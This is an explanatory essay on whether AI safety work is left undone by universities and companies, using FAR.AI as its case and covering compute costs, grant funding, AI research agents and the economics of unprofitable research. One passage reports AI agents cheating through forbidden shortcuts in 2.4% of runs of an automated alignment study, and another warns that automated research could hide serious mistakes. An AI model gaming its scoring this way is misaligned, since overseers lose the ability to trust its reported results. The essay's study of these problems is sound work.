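# AI safety research that universities and companies leave undone: large projects and unprofitable work

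## The argument and the institutions it is about

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. University scientists and the companies that build the systems do some of this research. Several nonprofits exist largely because their founders think that universities and companies leave important work undone. One of these nonprofits is FAR.AI, in Berkeley, California, which started in July 2022. According to one early summary of its purpose, it supports projects that are too large or complex for academia to lead, or unsuited to the commercial sector because they are unprofitable.

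That summary comes from *What is FAR AI's research agenda?*, a second-hand entry on a question-and-answer site about AI safety. FAR.AI now says that it concentrates on work that may be too large or resource-intensive for academia and that the commercial sector often overlooks for "lack of immediate profitability". The summary joins these two conditions with "or" instead of "and".

### From "or" to "and"

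Using "or" rather than "and" changes which projects qualify. Under "or", a project qualifies if it is either too large for a university group or not worth a company's money. A theorem that one doctoral student could prove in a year would qualify because no company would earn anything from it. A filter against dangerous requests that every AI company wants for its own products would also qualify because it takes fifty engineers to build. But a university can pay for the theorem and a company will pay for the filter, so neither is much of a reason to set up a new kind of institution. Under "and", a project must meet both conditions, so nobody at a university or a company has both the means and the motive to take it on.

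The number of projects that are both large and unprofitable is a separate question from how many are large or how many are unprofitable. Suppose there were 100 possible safety projects, 40 of them too large for a university group and 50 of them unprofitable. The "or" claim would cover between 50 and 90 projects. The "and" claim could cover as many as 40, or none if companies would pay for all the large ones. Showing that large projects exist and that unprofitable ones exist therefore proves the "or" claim but not the "and" claim.

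The change may not mean much, though, because FAR.AI had already joined the two conditions in late 2023. In *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), published that November, it said that it focused on agendas too large for individual academic or independent researchers "but" too early-stage to interest most for-profit organisations. Like "and", this "but" means that both conditions must hold. Ten days later, in *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the second condition had become "not aligned with the interests of for-profit organizations". The question-and-answer entry also lists as ongoing a project on the Go-playing program KataGo that FAR.AI was running in November 2023, so the two versions probably circulated at about the same time. The "or" may just be an outsider's loose summary.

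The reason given for companies staying away did change from one version to the next. FAR.AI's mission statement in its 2023 US tax filing, reproduced in Kindora's *FAR AI INC*, describes research "not yet ready for commercialization by industry". FAR.AI's donation page, *FAR.AI*, has the same sentence, and the podcast host Soroush Pour uses nearly the same words in *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave*, where he introduces the organisation's research as "not ready for commercialisation". A donor may have to fund work that is not yet ready for the market only until a company takes it over, but would have to fund unprofitable work to the end. Evidence for funding one kind of work is therefore not evidence for funding the other.

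The other half of the claim is similarly loose. "Too large for individual academic researchers" is a weaker claim than "too large for academia", because a project can be too much for one professor but still feasible for five universities working together.

FAR.AI's founders originally made a different complaint. In their launch post, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* (FAR.AI's first name), they said that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but lacked the institutional framework and hiring pipeline to get them. They offered these researchers "a technical team as a service". Their complaint was about staff, which is close to the argument's condition about size, and not about profit.

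### What AI safety research consists of

Much of the field works on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* defines it a little more broadly, as making AI act in accordance with human values. Alignment is hard because nobody can write down everything they want as a formula. Developers instead train systems on human judgements, and small errors in what a system learns from them can have dangerous consequences. FAR.AI's *2023 Alignment Research Updates* describes a method that Jérémy Scheurer and others developed for training a model on written comments instead of scores. With 100 samples of this feedback, they could train a language model to summarise text.

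A system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change or when someone tries to make it fail. Tony Wang and colleagues showed that Go programs that play better than any human still have catastrophic weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. This is evidence that AI systems in general do not become robust merely by becoming very good at their tasks.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. A team under Nora Belrose built the tuned lens, a tool that translates the activity at each layer of a language model into a guess about the next word, so researchers can see at which layer a prediction forms. Evaluation means testing what a finished system can and will do. Ian McKenzie and others searched for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, since such faults would presumably grow as companies built larger models. They found only a few, and other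 researchers later showed that performance on many of these recovers in still larger models.

### Three kinds of institution

A university group consists of a professor, some doctoral students and perhaps a few other staff. Most of its money comes from fixed-term grants, each for a project that the professor has described in advance. The group produces papers because students need them for their degrees and the professor needs them for the next grant. One example of a grant fund is the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 and is led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI, the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Its grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and recipients may also get access to computing power.

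Professors have a great deal of freedom to choose their research questions, but academic researchers have less pay and equipment than those in industry. Transformer estimates that the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Academics with access to GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, typically have between one and eight, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), while a researcher in industry may have thousands.

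A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Customers and investors fund it, and its safety researchers share a budget with the rest of the company. They can work on models whose internals outsiders never see. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the most advanced models. But Transformer reports that access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

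The company also decides which research to release. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that there was room for research without a commercial application even as the commercial side grew, but he suspected that insulating such research would be harder now. Another former OpenAI employee, who did not want to be named, described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers before release, mostly to check how they would look. This is one person's account of one company, but it fits a wider pattern that *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes from press reports, in which corporate research teams have moved closer to product teams and companies keep more of their findings to themselves.

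An independent research organisation belongs to neither a university nor an AI developer. Besides FAR.AI, the examples include Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit whose purpose is to test frontier models. Most of the money is philanthropic. US federal agencies have shown little appetite for alignment research, as Transformer tells it, and so these organisations turned to donors who worry about the risks of very powerful AI. Many of those donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to wherever it does the most good. (Transformer knows this world at close quarters, since its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors.)

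*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names FAR.AI's principal supporters for 2025, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a policy research centre) and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The three kinds of institution therefore differ in who employs and directs the researchers, but money passes between them fairly often. OpenAI, for example, put money into the Alignment Project and says it had no influence on which projects were selected.

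The independent organisations came into being partly because academics did not take alignment seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about 25 years ago, long before studying AI required large amounts of computing power. For most of the time since then, as Krueger recalled, academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", so a researcher who wanted to work on it had to find a donor even for an inexpensive project. That obstacle has shrunk a good deal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says that academia has no shortage of students. The case for a separate kind of institution must now rest more on the work that university groups cannot afford and companies will not fund.

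### The five premises

In some fields, universities and companies divide research between them easily. The MIT researcher Neil Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of pharmaceuticals, where academics can identify a new drug target at reasonable cost and companies have the resources for clinical trials. He saw no similar division in AI, because new functions for ChatGPT have to be built on the whole existing model, which the company owns and academics could not afford to rebuild. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, told Transformer that academic computer science does not have the structure to support training a frontier model, which takes 100,000 chips and a team of expensive engineers. Thompson was talking about AI research in general and Gleave about training frontier models, but plenty of safety research does not require building such a model. These observations alone therefore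 do not justify funding independent organisations. The full argument for doing so has five premises.

1. Some AI safety projects need more staff, computing power or coordination than a university group can supply.
2. Companies will not pay for some AI safety work, because it would earn them too little.
3. Some important projects meet both conditions: a university group cannot lead them and a company does not find them worth paying for. These projects are the gap.
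4. Independent research organisations can carry out projects in the gap.
5. Money given to these organisations adds work that nobody would otherwise have done.

If all five hold, a donor who wants to reduce the harm from AI has a reason to give to such organisations.

The claim about university groups can be true even if universities do a great deal of excellent safety research. In a discussion of *The role of academia in AI safety* on a forum for effective altruists, a commenter who had drawn up a wish-list of safety projects found several clearly well suited to academia and several others "a terrible fit". The argument is only about the projects that fit badly. Similarly, the claim about companies is about what a firm gets back for its money, not how much its staff care about safety. Many of them may care a great deal and still be unable to justify a team of twenty to whoever sets the budget.

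The word "important" first appears in the premise about the gap, where it is needed to exclude bad ideas. A project may be both expensive and unprofitable because it is a bad idea, in which case universities and companies are right not to pursue it.

The argument assumes that independent organisations can do this work, and FAR.AI makes that claim about itself when it recruits. In its advertisement for a *Research Engineer*, it promises technical research "at a scale surpassing academia" together with the research freedom of a nonprofit. Any employer has reason to describe itself favourably, but the argument does require both qualities. Without the freedom, an organisation would be in much the same position as a company, and without the scale it would be another university group.

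The last premise compares what happens if the donor gives with what happens if the donor keeps the money. Suppose a donor pays a million dollars for a large public collection of examples of AI systems deceiving their users. If no one else would ever have assembled it, the collection exists only because of the donation. If a company would have released something similar a year later, the donation made such a collection available a year earlier. If another foundation was ready to pay, the donation mainly freed that foundation's million for its next-best project, which may be nearly as good or much worse. The work is the same in all three cases, so visiting the organisation would not show which one applies.

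The "or" version of the claim is too broad. It does not depend on the premise about the gap, because it covers every large project and every unprofitable one, including the doctoral student's theorem and the company's filter. A donor who pays for either has probably added very little.

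## What makes a project too large or too complex for a university group

The first of the five premises is that some safety projects need more than a university group can supply, because they are too large, too complex, or both. A project's size is how much money, staff time and compute it uses. Compute is the computing power for training, running or studying AI models. A project's complexity is how many things somebody has to coordinate, such as researchers from different specialities, software that needs regular maintenance, and agreements with whoever controls the models or the data.

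Some large projects are simple. Suppose a researcher wants to know how training data affects a model's honesty. She trains ten copies of the same language model, each on a different selection of text, and gives them all the same tests. This takes a lot of compute, but she can use the same training procedure for every copy, and once it works she mostly has to wait.

Other projects are small but complex. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Each agent had $3,000 of credit for an AI model, plus some GPU time. That is cheap by the standards of the field, but the study took 24 authors from ten institutions, two research teams willing to share their questions before publication,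 and software that could keep an agent working for six days. Its two lead authors are at Princeton, so academics can lead a project this complex. Academics often collaborate across institutions and may find it easier to coordinate colleagues than to keep a large computing system running.

### Ten models on four GPUs

A short calculation gives the cost of the ten-model study. A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that it reads. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text, that comes to

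6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² operations.

If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, training one model takes about 14,600 GPU-hours, or 152 days on four GPUs. Training ten models on the same four GPUs takes more than four years, which would leave a doctoral student who started on arrival little time to test them.

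Timings on real hardware lead to a similar estimate. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed a few training steps on various GPUs and extrapolated to complete runs. They estimated that four H100s would take 69 days to train Pythia-6.9B, an open model of nearly the same size, on the roughly 300 billion tokens its developers used. At 500 billion tokens, each model would take about 117 days, and ten would take a little over three years. On four A100s, an older chip that more academics have, ten would take nearly eight years. Neither estimate includes time for crashes or a failed first attempt.

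The study's cost in dollars looks less daunting. The ten models would cost about $146,000 for every dollar in the hourly price of an H100 GPU. In 2024 a machine with four H100s cost about $130,000, according to Khandelwal and colleagues, or roughly 74 cents per GPU-hour if it ran continuously for five years. At that rate the ten models would cost about $108,000, before electricity and staff. Renting would cost more. Amazon charged about $1.85 per GPU-hour to reserve eight A100s for five years, and because A100s are slower, the total would be around $510,000. These are 2024 prices, so they give only a rough idea of the cost today.

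Even the higher figure is less than the £1 million that the Alignment Project will pay for its largest grants. With 64 H100s instead of four, all ten models would be ready in about three months. The study is too large for a university group mainly because the group has few GPUs at a time, so a grant to rent many GPUs for a short period would remove much of the difficulty. But trying to finish a large project quickly can also make it complex. Here, somebody would have to make 64 GPUs in eight separate machines work on the same problem, which is harder than using four in one machine.

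### How much compute academics have

The assumption of four GPUs comes from a survey in the same paper. Khandelwal and colleagues circulated it for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, most of them doctoral students. They could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped could use them for weeks. Most (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said that their institution's cluster could not combine several machines for one job. Those 41% could not run the 64-GPU version of the study even if their cluster had enough GPUs.

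The survey's fifty respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample, and people short of GPUs may have been more likely to answer. Two years later, Allen and Taufer (2026) still cite both the four GPUs and the 85% in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* The averages also hide wide differences between respondents. One Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer. Spending by American computing departments is also uneven. Allen and Taufer report that it rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile in the most recent year but hardly changed at the 25th. A project that is too large for most university groups may therefore be feasible for a few.

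Academic groups produced about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The paper examined 650 notable models and counted as large those in the top quarter for compute compared with others of their time. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. A model could count as notable for being widely used, which would have favoured companies with many customers, so the researchers left out models that qualified only in that way. The decline has since gone further, and for 2024 Allen and Taufer cite a count in which industry produced nearly 90% of notable models and academia none.

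These figures cover only the training of large models. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academics may prefer other subjects, because small improvements in a well-explored area are worth more to a company than to a scientist looking for something new. Most academics in the 2024 survey used their GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones, and only 17% trained even sub-billion-parameter models from scratch. The ten-model study is among the more expensive projects a safety researcher might want to do. A researcher studying how to make a model more honest, rather than how it became dishonest, could often start with one that somebody else had trained.

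### Staff, grants and papers

Universities rarely employ engineers who can make 64 GPUs work together. Dividing a model among many chips and restarting a run when some of them fail are specialist jobs. Besiroglu and colleagues describe running large clusters as a discipline of its own, with dedicated staff, whereas individuals or very small teams do most doctoral research in machine learning. A professor can hire an engineer on a grant, but only until the money runs out. If a student writes the software instead, it may lose its only maintainer when the student graduates.

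Students usually need first-author papers for their degrees, and a project with fifteen contributors has only one first author, or perhaps two. The others may learn a lot, but they could spend two years on work that counts for little when they look for a job. A professor who cares about her students will hesitate to ask this of them, however important the project is. A company or nonprofit can instead pay all fifteen people a salary.

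Grants limit both the size of a project and the time a professor has for it. In the 2025 financial year, the US National Science Foundation, a main funder of academic computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants than the year before, and the success rate for applications fell from 26% to 19%. At 19%, researchers write about five proposals on average for each one that succeeds. Allen and Taufer add that universities do not recover the cost of failed proposals. In their experience, universities also treat winning grants as a sign of excellence, so a young professor has reason to propose whatever is most likely to win.

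But the foundation's total spending stayed level as the number of new grants fell. Allen and Taufer think more of the money is going to fewer, larger efforts. This is bad for most applicants, but it could help a well-connected university lead a large project. They mention a $293 million programme of the US Department of Energy that opened in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later. A university with an established team and plenty of administrators could meet that deadline, while a professor starting from nothing probably could not.

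There is more disagreement about whether the pressure to publish does harm. In the forum discussion *The role of academia in AI safety*, one commenter complained that academics who need papers choose problems they can solve quickly with current systems and avoid the central difficulties. The original poster replied that academia demands well-defined problems and concrete solutions, which a young field needs to make progress. On interpretability, a sceptic of academia pointed to Chris Olah, whose teams at OpenAI and Anthropic had done much of the work on reverse-engineering neural networks. The original poster answered with SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's output, which came from universities. The SHAP paper had two authors and the LIME paper three, which fits the view that academics do well with projects of a size that suits them.

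Universities and independent organisations both need a developer's permission to examine the parameters of a closed model, and the developer can refuse however many staff they have or however much they offer to pay. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend structured access, which lets approved researchers study a model under the developer's controls, but they found no standard terms for it, so each group has to negotiate its own. Many academics instead study open-weight models, which anyone can download, although this can't settle a question about one particular closed model. Google released an open-weight model called BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, investigated models of that family or used them in experiments.

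### Whether compute is the main shortage

A shortage of GPUs does not necessarily hold research back. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States about what limited their work. The survey drew its sample from about 27,000 authors of papers and 3,900 people in industry, and received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones. Of those who replied, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or programmers, and about a fifth would first buy compute.

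They also reported rejecting or abandoning projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. In the previous two years, 43% had not rejected any project for lack of compute. Academics worried only slightly more than industry researchers about future access to compute, and the difference was not statistically significant. CSET adds in its own report on the survey that most academics did not consider compute a major reason to leave for industry.

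CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* took place in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Many respondents worked on computer vision or robotics. Respondents who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough, and the academics among them were the most worried of all. A researcher who studies large language models today probably has more in common with these heavy users than with the survey's average respondent.

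Another finding was that academics and industry researchers used similar numbers of GPU-hours, but they may have done very different amounts of computing, because some GPUs are much faster than others. In the timings by Khandelwal and colleagues, a model with a billion parameters takes 77 days to train on four desktop GPUs (RTX 3090s) and eight days on four H100s. Two researchers could report the same GPU-hours even though one had done nearly ten times as much computing. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using slower GPUs.

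Researchers also adapt their plans to the resources they have. One respondent deliberately chose projects that did not depend on compute, and thought there were "several lifetimes worth" of them. Someone who plans this way never has to reject a project for lack of GPUs, because they don't consider projects that need a lot of compute. The remark is a fair reason to think that academics without GPUs can do useful work, but it leaves open whether some of the projects they avoid are important.

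The survey casts doubt on the idea that most academics are held back mainly by a lack of compute, but it doesn't refute the premise, which is also about staff. It supports FAR.AI's founders, who originally complained of a shortage of collaborators. A donor who believed these answers would fund engineers before GPUs.

### Many small contributions

University groups might do a great deal for safety without ever leading a large project. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued in 2020 that *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. By comparison, one annual review of explicit safety research, most of it connected with effective altruism, covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. Even if only a tiny fraction of academic work helped with the control of very advanced AI, it could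 add up to as much as the specialists were doing. Leech wrote the relevant fraction as

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of academic AI research makes systems more capable, and that 5% of that work also makes present systems safer. Suppose another 2% of academic AI research is directly about the safety of present systems, and that 10% of all this short-term safety work carries over to the long-term problem. Then 0.65% of academic AI research helps with the long-term problem, which is equivalent to about 585 people out of 90,000. Leech assumed that an hour of such work was worth 80% less than an hour of work aimed directly at the problem, which reduces the 585 to the equivalent of 117 specialists, about as many as there were.

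The result depends heavily on SL. If making present systems safer teaches nothing about controlling much more powerful ones, SL is zero and so is the academic contribution. Leech acknowledged this and warned readers not to trust his model's averages.

Several commenters accepted the direction of the argument but thought the discount was too small. One, whom others in the thread call Buck, guessed that specialists had produced about 70% of the field's value, because alignment needs focused attention and people who are trying to do something else rarely solve its core problems. In the illustration above, his guess would raise the discount from 80% to about 92%. He also pointed out that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, then called two results from a single year of specialist work more significant. Another commenter thought that working on a relevant topic without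 knowing about the larger danger might make the work 10% less useful, or 98%. Guesses that far apart leave the model's result very uncertain. Leech later reviewed his own post and judged that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

Even if the argument is right, the ten-model study is no easier for a university. Leech counted people, most of whom work on small projects of their own, and no number of small projects produces ten trained models. A small project could make the study unnecessary by answering the same question more cheaply. Another commenter argued that neglecting one approach is acceptable when a second can replace it, but that some parts of safety may all be necessary, in which case extra work on one does not make up for the absence of another.

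### What AI agents change

AI agents have begun to do some of the work that university groups lack the staff to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic had agents try to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes or obeying a disguised harmful request. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score from a separate program. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' findings.

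For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for correcting seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not see their results and try again. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, and it was partly due to luck because the measurements were imprecise.

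An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, and the same number of human hours would cost $36,000. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, or about three days on a single GPU, excluding the computing for the tests. A doctoral student with one modern GPU could probably afford a project like this, although a few years ago it would have taken a team.

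But this is cheap only because each attempt is cheap. If every attempt meant training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, as in the ten-model study, 150 attempts would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, or over 60 years on four GPUs. Agents save staff time partly by trying many more things than a person would, which uses compute that somebody has to pay for. They make a project smaller if its experiments are cheap, but may make it larger if they are expensive.

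People also had to choose and validate the tests in advance. For each fault, Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scoring, and kept another one hidden from the agents to check that any improvement was real. They also used another AI model to read the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts. Even so, they found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Other groups can now reuse the system, since the code and benchmarks are public. But for a fault that nobody can measure yet, a group would have to develop the tests first, which the agents in this study did not attempt.

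Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents two questions of this more open kind. The first, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The second, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto, was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. In six days the agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original teams rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

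The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, poorly designed tests, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. One tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two papers are a very small sample. However, nearly all the same faults appeared when the team repeated one of the experiments with a different company's model and software. The team plans to test newer models on more papers.

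The agents did much better at the engineering. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix, but the agents fixed everything except one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. A university group that cannot keep an engineer on its payroll may benefit from this more than a company that already has fifty. If agents can do the same on larger systems, which neither study tested, a lack of engineers will become a weaker reason to call a project too complex for academia.

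Somebody still has to decide whether the results are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how a programme of automated research could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither the agents nor the humans notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe system. According to the paper, much of alignment research consists of tasks with no clear test of success, which makes such mistakes hard to catch. Experienced people would then have to check the work, even if it cost little to produce. Leech counted senior researchers among academia's main advantages, since the specialist organisations had too few people who could guide juniors. Buck doubted that most of those professors had much useful to say about safety.

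## Why companies do not pay for some safety research

Companies can hire the engineers and buy the GPUs that university groups lack. The second premise is that they still won't pay for some safety research, because it would earn them too little. This can happen even when the research is worth far more than it costs, if most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the company. Economists worked out the reasons around 1960, while trying to explain why private firms do too little basic science.

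### The share a company can keep

Economists use the word appropriability for the share of a project's benefit that its funder can keep. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). The project is an excellent investment for society, but a company that keeps 5% of the benefit, through extra sales and fewer lawsuits, would gain only $5 million, so it doesn't fund the project.

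If B is the total benefit, C the cost and s the company's share, society gains from the project whenever B is greater than C, but the company gains only when

s × B > C.

In the example, the company would have to keep more than 10%.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why those who produce knowledge tend to capture only a small share of its value. Copying information costs very little, so the first buyer can pass it on to everybody else. Buyers also can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagined that someone discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose benefits, and so does an inventor who goes on to examine similar metals, but no workable patent law could make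 all of them pay. A company that discovered which training methods make AI models deceptive would likewise struggle to charge every developer who then avoided those methods.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because its results are useful mainly for doing more research. He also thought firms would avoid risky projects, because insuring researchers against failure would weaken their motivation to succeed. A very large company can partly insure itself by running many projects that are each small compared with its revenue.

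A company can sometimes increase its share by keeping the results secret. Suppose the company in the example sold the only AI model with the new protection. It might attract enough customers to gain $12 million, and so go ahead with the project. But its competitors' users would go without the protection, so the project might prevent only $30 million of harm instead of $100 million. Arrow also noticed that the more of a discovery's value a firm keeps for itself, the less everyone else uses the discovery.

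Richard Nelson had published a similar argument in 1959, and he looked back on both papers in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006). He still thought that basic science should be open to everyone, but he had come to believe that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too simply. In many real projects, the people involved had not imagined what eventually happened, so they could not have given it a probability. The $100 million in the example is therefore more precise than any estimate a safety researcher could give a finance department or a donor.

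Nelson had also grown dissatisfied with explaining universities and other public institutions purely as a response to market failures. Showing that markets do something badly does not explain how another institution does it well. The same objection applies to the argument for independent research organisations, because companies' refusal to pay for a project does not show that a nonprofit could carry it out.

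The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), which is about US government support for computing research, acknowledges several serious theoretical objections to the economic case for subsidising research. But it finds that the evidence supports the usual presumption that markets alone would invest too little in new scientific and technical knowledge.

### Five companies and one project

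A public good is something that many can use at once and that is hard to keep from those who don't pay for it. A published safety technique is a good example, because one company's use of it doesn't leave less for others. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1998) describes how firms "free-ride" on improvements that others have discovered, benefiting without contributing to the cost.

Suppose that five AI companies would each keep 5% of the benefit from the $10 million project. Together they would gain $25 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million and come out $3 million ahead. But a company that stayed out while the other four paid would gain the full $5 million, so each would prefer to let the others pay, and if all of them wait, the project never happens.

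Companies might still agree to share the cost. Two companies would only break even, but three would make a profit, and each of the three might contribute if it believed the project would collapse without its share. The Frontier Model Forum exists partly to help AI companies cooperate on safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) discusses some of the difficulties of cooperating on research into how different companies' systems interact. Working across organisations takes effort, companies don't like to discuss trade secrets, and they may worry about competition law, although the law often allows cooperation that benefits the public.

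If the five companies merged, the new company would keep 25% of the benefit and would have good reason to pay for the research. But an industry with fewer companies would not necessarily do more safety research. Arrow showed that a monopolist has less to gain from a cost-cutting invention than an inventor who sells it to competing firms, because the monopolist already makes a profit and gains only the increase in that profit. A company without competitors may also have less to fear from customers unhappy with its safety record.

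Liability can give a company a reason to fund this research. Suppose a new law makes one of the five companies pay for more of the harm its systems cause, so that its share of the benefit from preventing that harm rises from 5% to 12%. It would then gain $12 million from a $10 million project, so it would pay for the whole project even though the other four would still free-ride.

However, a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose the $100 million of expected harm comes from a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. A company worth $100 billion could lose at most a tenth of the $1 trillion, so preventing the disaster is worth at most $10 million to it, which is what the project costs. No law could raise its share of the harm to 12%. Liability therefore gives companies a stronger reason to prevent frequent, moderate harms than the rare, enormous ones that worry many safety researchers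 most.

Liability can even discourage safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had shown how its products could be unsafe. The company might therefore prefer not to do that research.

### Four meanings of "unprofitable"

In the five-company example, safety research is unprofitable because its benefits spill over to others. People also call safety research unprofitable when it is not yet ready to sell, when its findings would hurt the company, or when it would delay a product. These differences matter to a donor because money solves some of these problems better than others.

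Spillovers are especially large when nobody can tell whose system caused the harm. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading algorithms helped to temporarily wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the US stock market. If AI systems from several companies caused something similar, it might be hard to blame any one company, so none has much reason to pay for prevention. A donor or government that funds this kind of research may have to keep paying for as long as it is needed.

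Research that is not yet ready to sell might need outside money only at the beginning. One example is debate, a method in which two copies of an AI system criticise each other's arguments so that a human judge can decide between them on subjects the judge does not fully understand. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer techniques that pay off sooner and more reliably. Still, even an owner who plans to sell a company next year can benefit from research with a distant payoff, because promising research can raise the sale price if the buyer believes in it.

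Some research is unwelcome to a company even if someone else pays for it. For example, a $100,000 study might reveal a fault that costs the company $20 million in sales. Strauss and colleagues see this problem in how companies treat their records of AI product use. The records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and the researchers consider keeping them private a rational response to competition and the risk of lawsuits. Someone outside the company would have to do such research, or a law would have to require it.

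Delay can also cost far more than the research. If a product would earn $20 million a week, a test that delays it by a month postpones about $80 million in sales, and the company may lose customers to a competitor. A donor is unlikely to cover that. A rule that made every company run the same test would reduce the cost, because nobody could get ahead by skipping it. Some safety measures can also make a product permanently worse. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to make complex plans and pursue them persistently, and Delaney and colleagues note that these tendencies also make people worry about systems that seek power. A method that suppressed them might make the system worse at managing the supply chain.

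### Three hard cases

Training from human feedback is the best-known safety technique that turned out to make money. People compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others described the method in 2017. According to Delaney and colleagues, it began as a safety technique, but its largest benefit was making AI systems much more helpful. A 2022 OpenAI paper that applied it to language models had about 13,000 citations when Strauss and colleagues collected their data.

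A donor looking for unprofitable safety research in 2017 might reasonably have chosen training AI systems with human feedback. Within a few years, companies had good commercial reasons to pay for it themselves, though the donation could still have done some good by making the method available sooner. Researchers still don't know how to use human feedback when the people giving it can't tell whether an answer is right. Companies have a commercial reason to work on this too, since customers will want systems that do work beyond the customers' own abilities.

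In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which kinds of safety improve as models become generally more capable. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a single capability score. They weighted the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the resulting score accounted for about 71% of it. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

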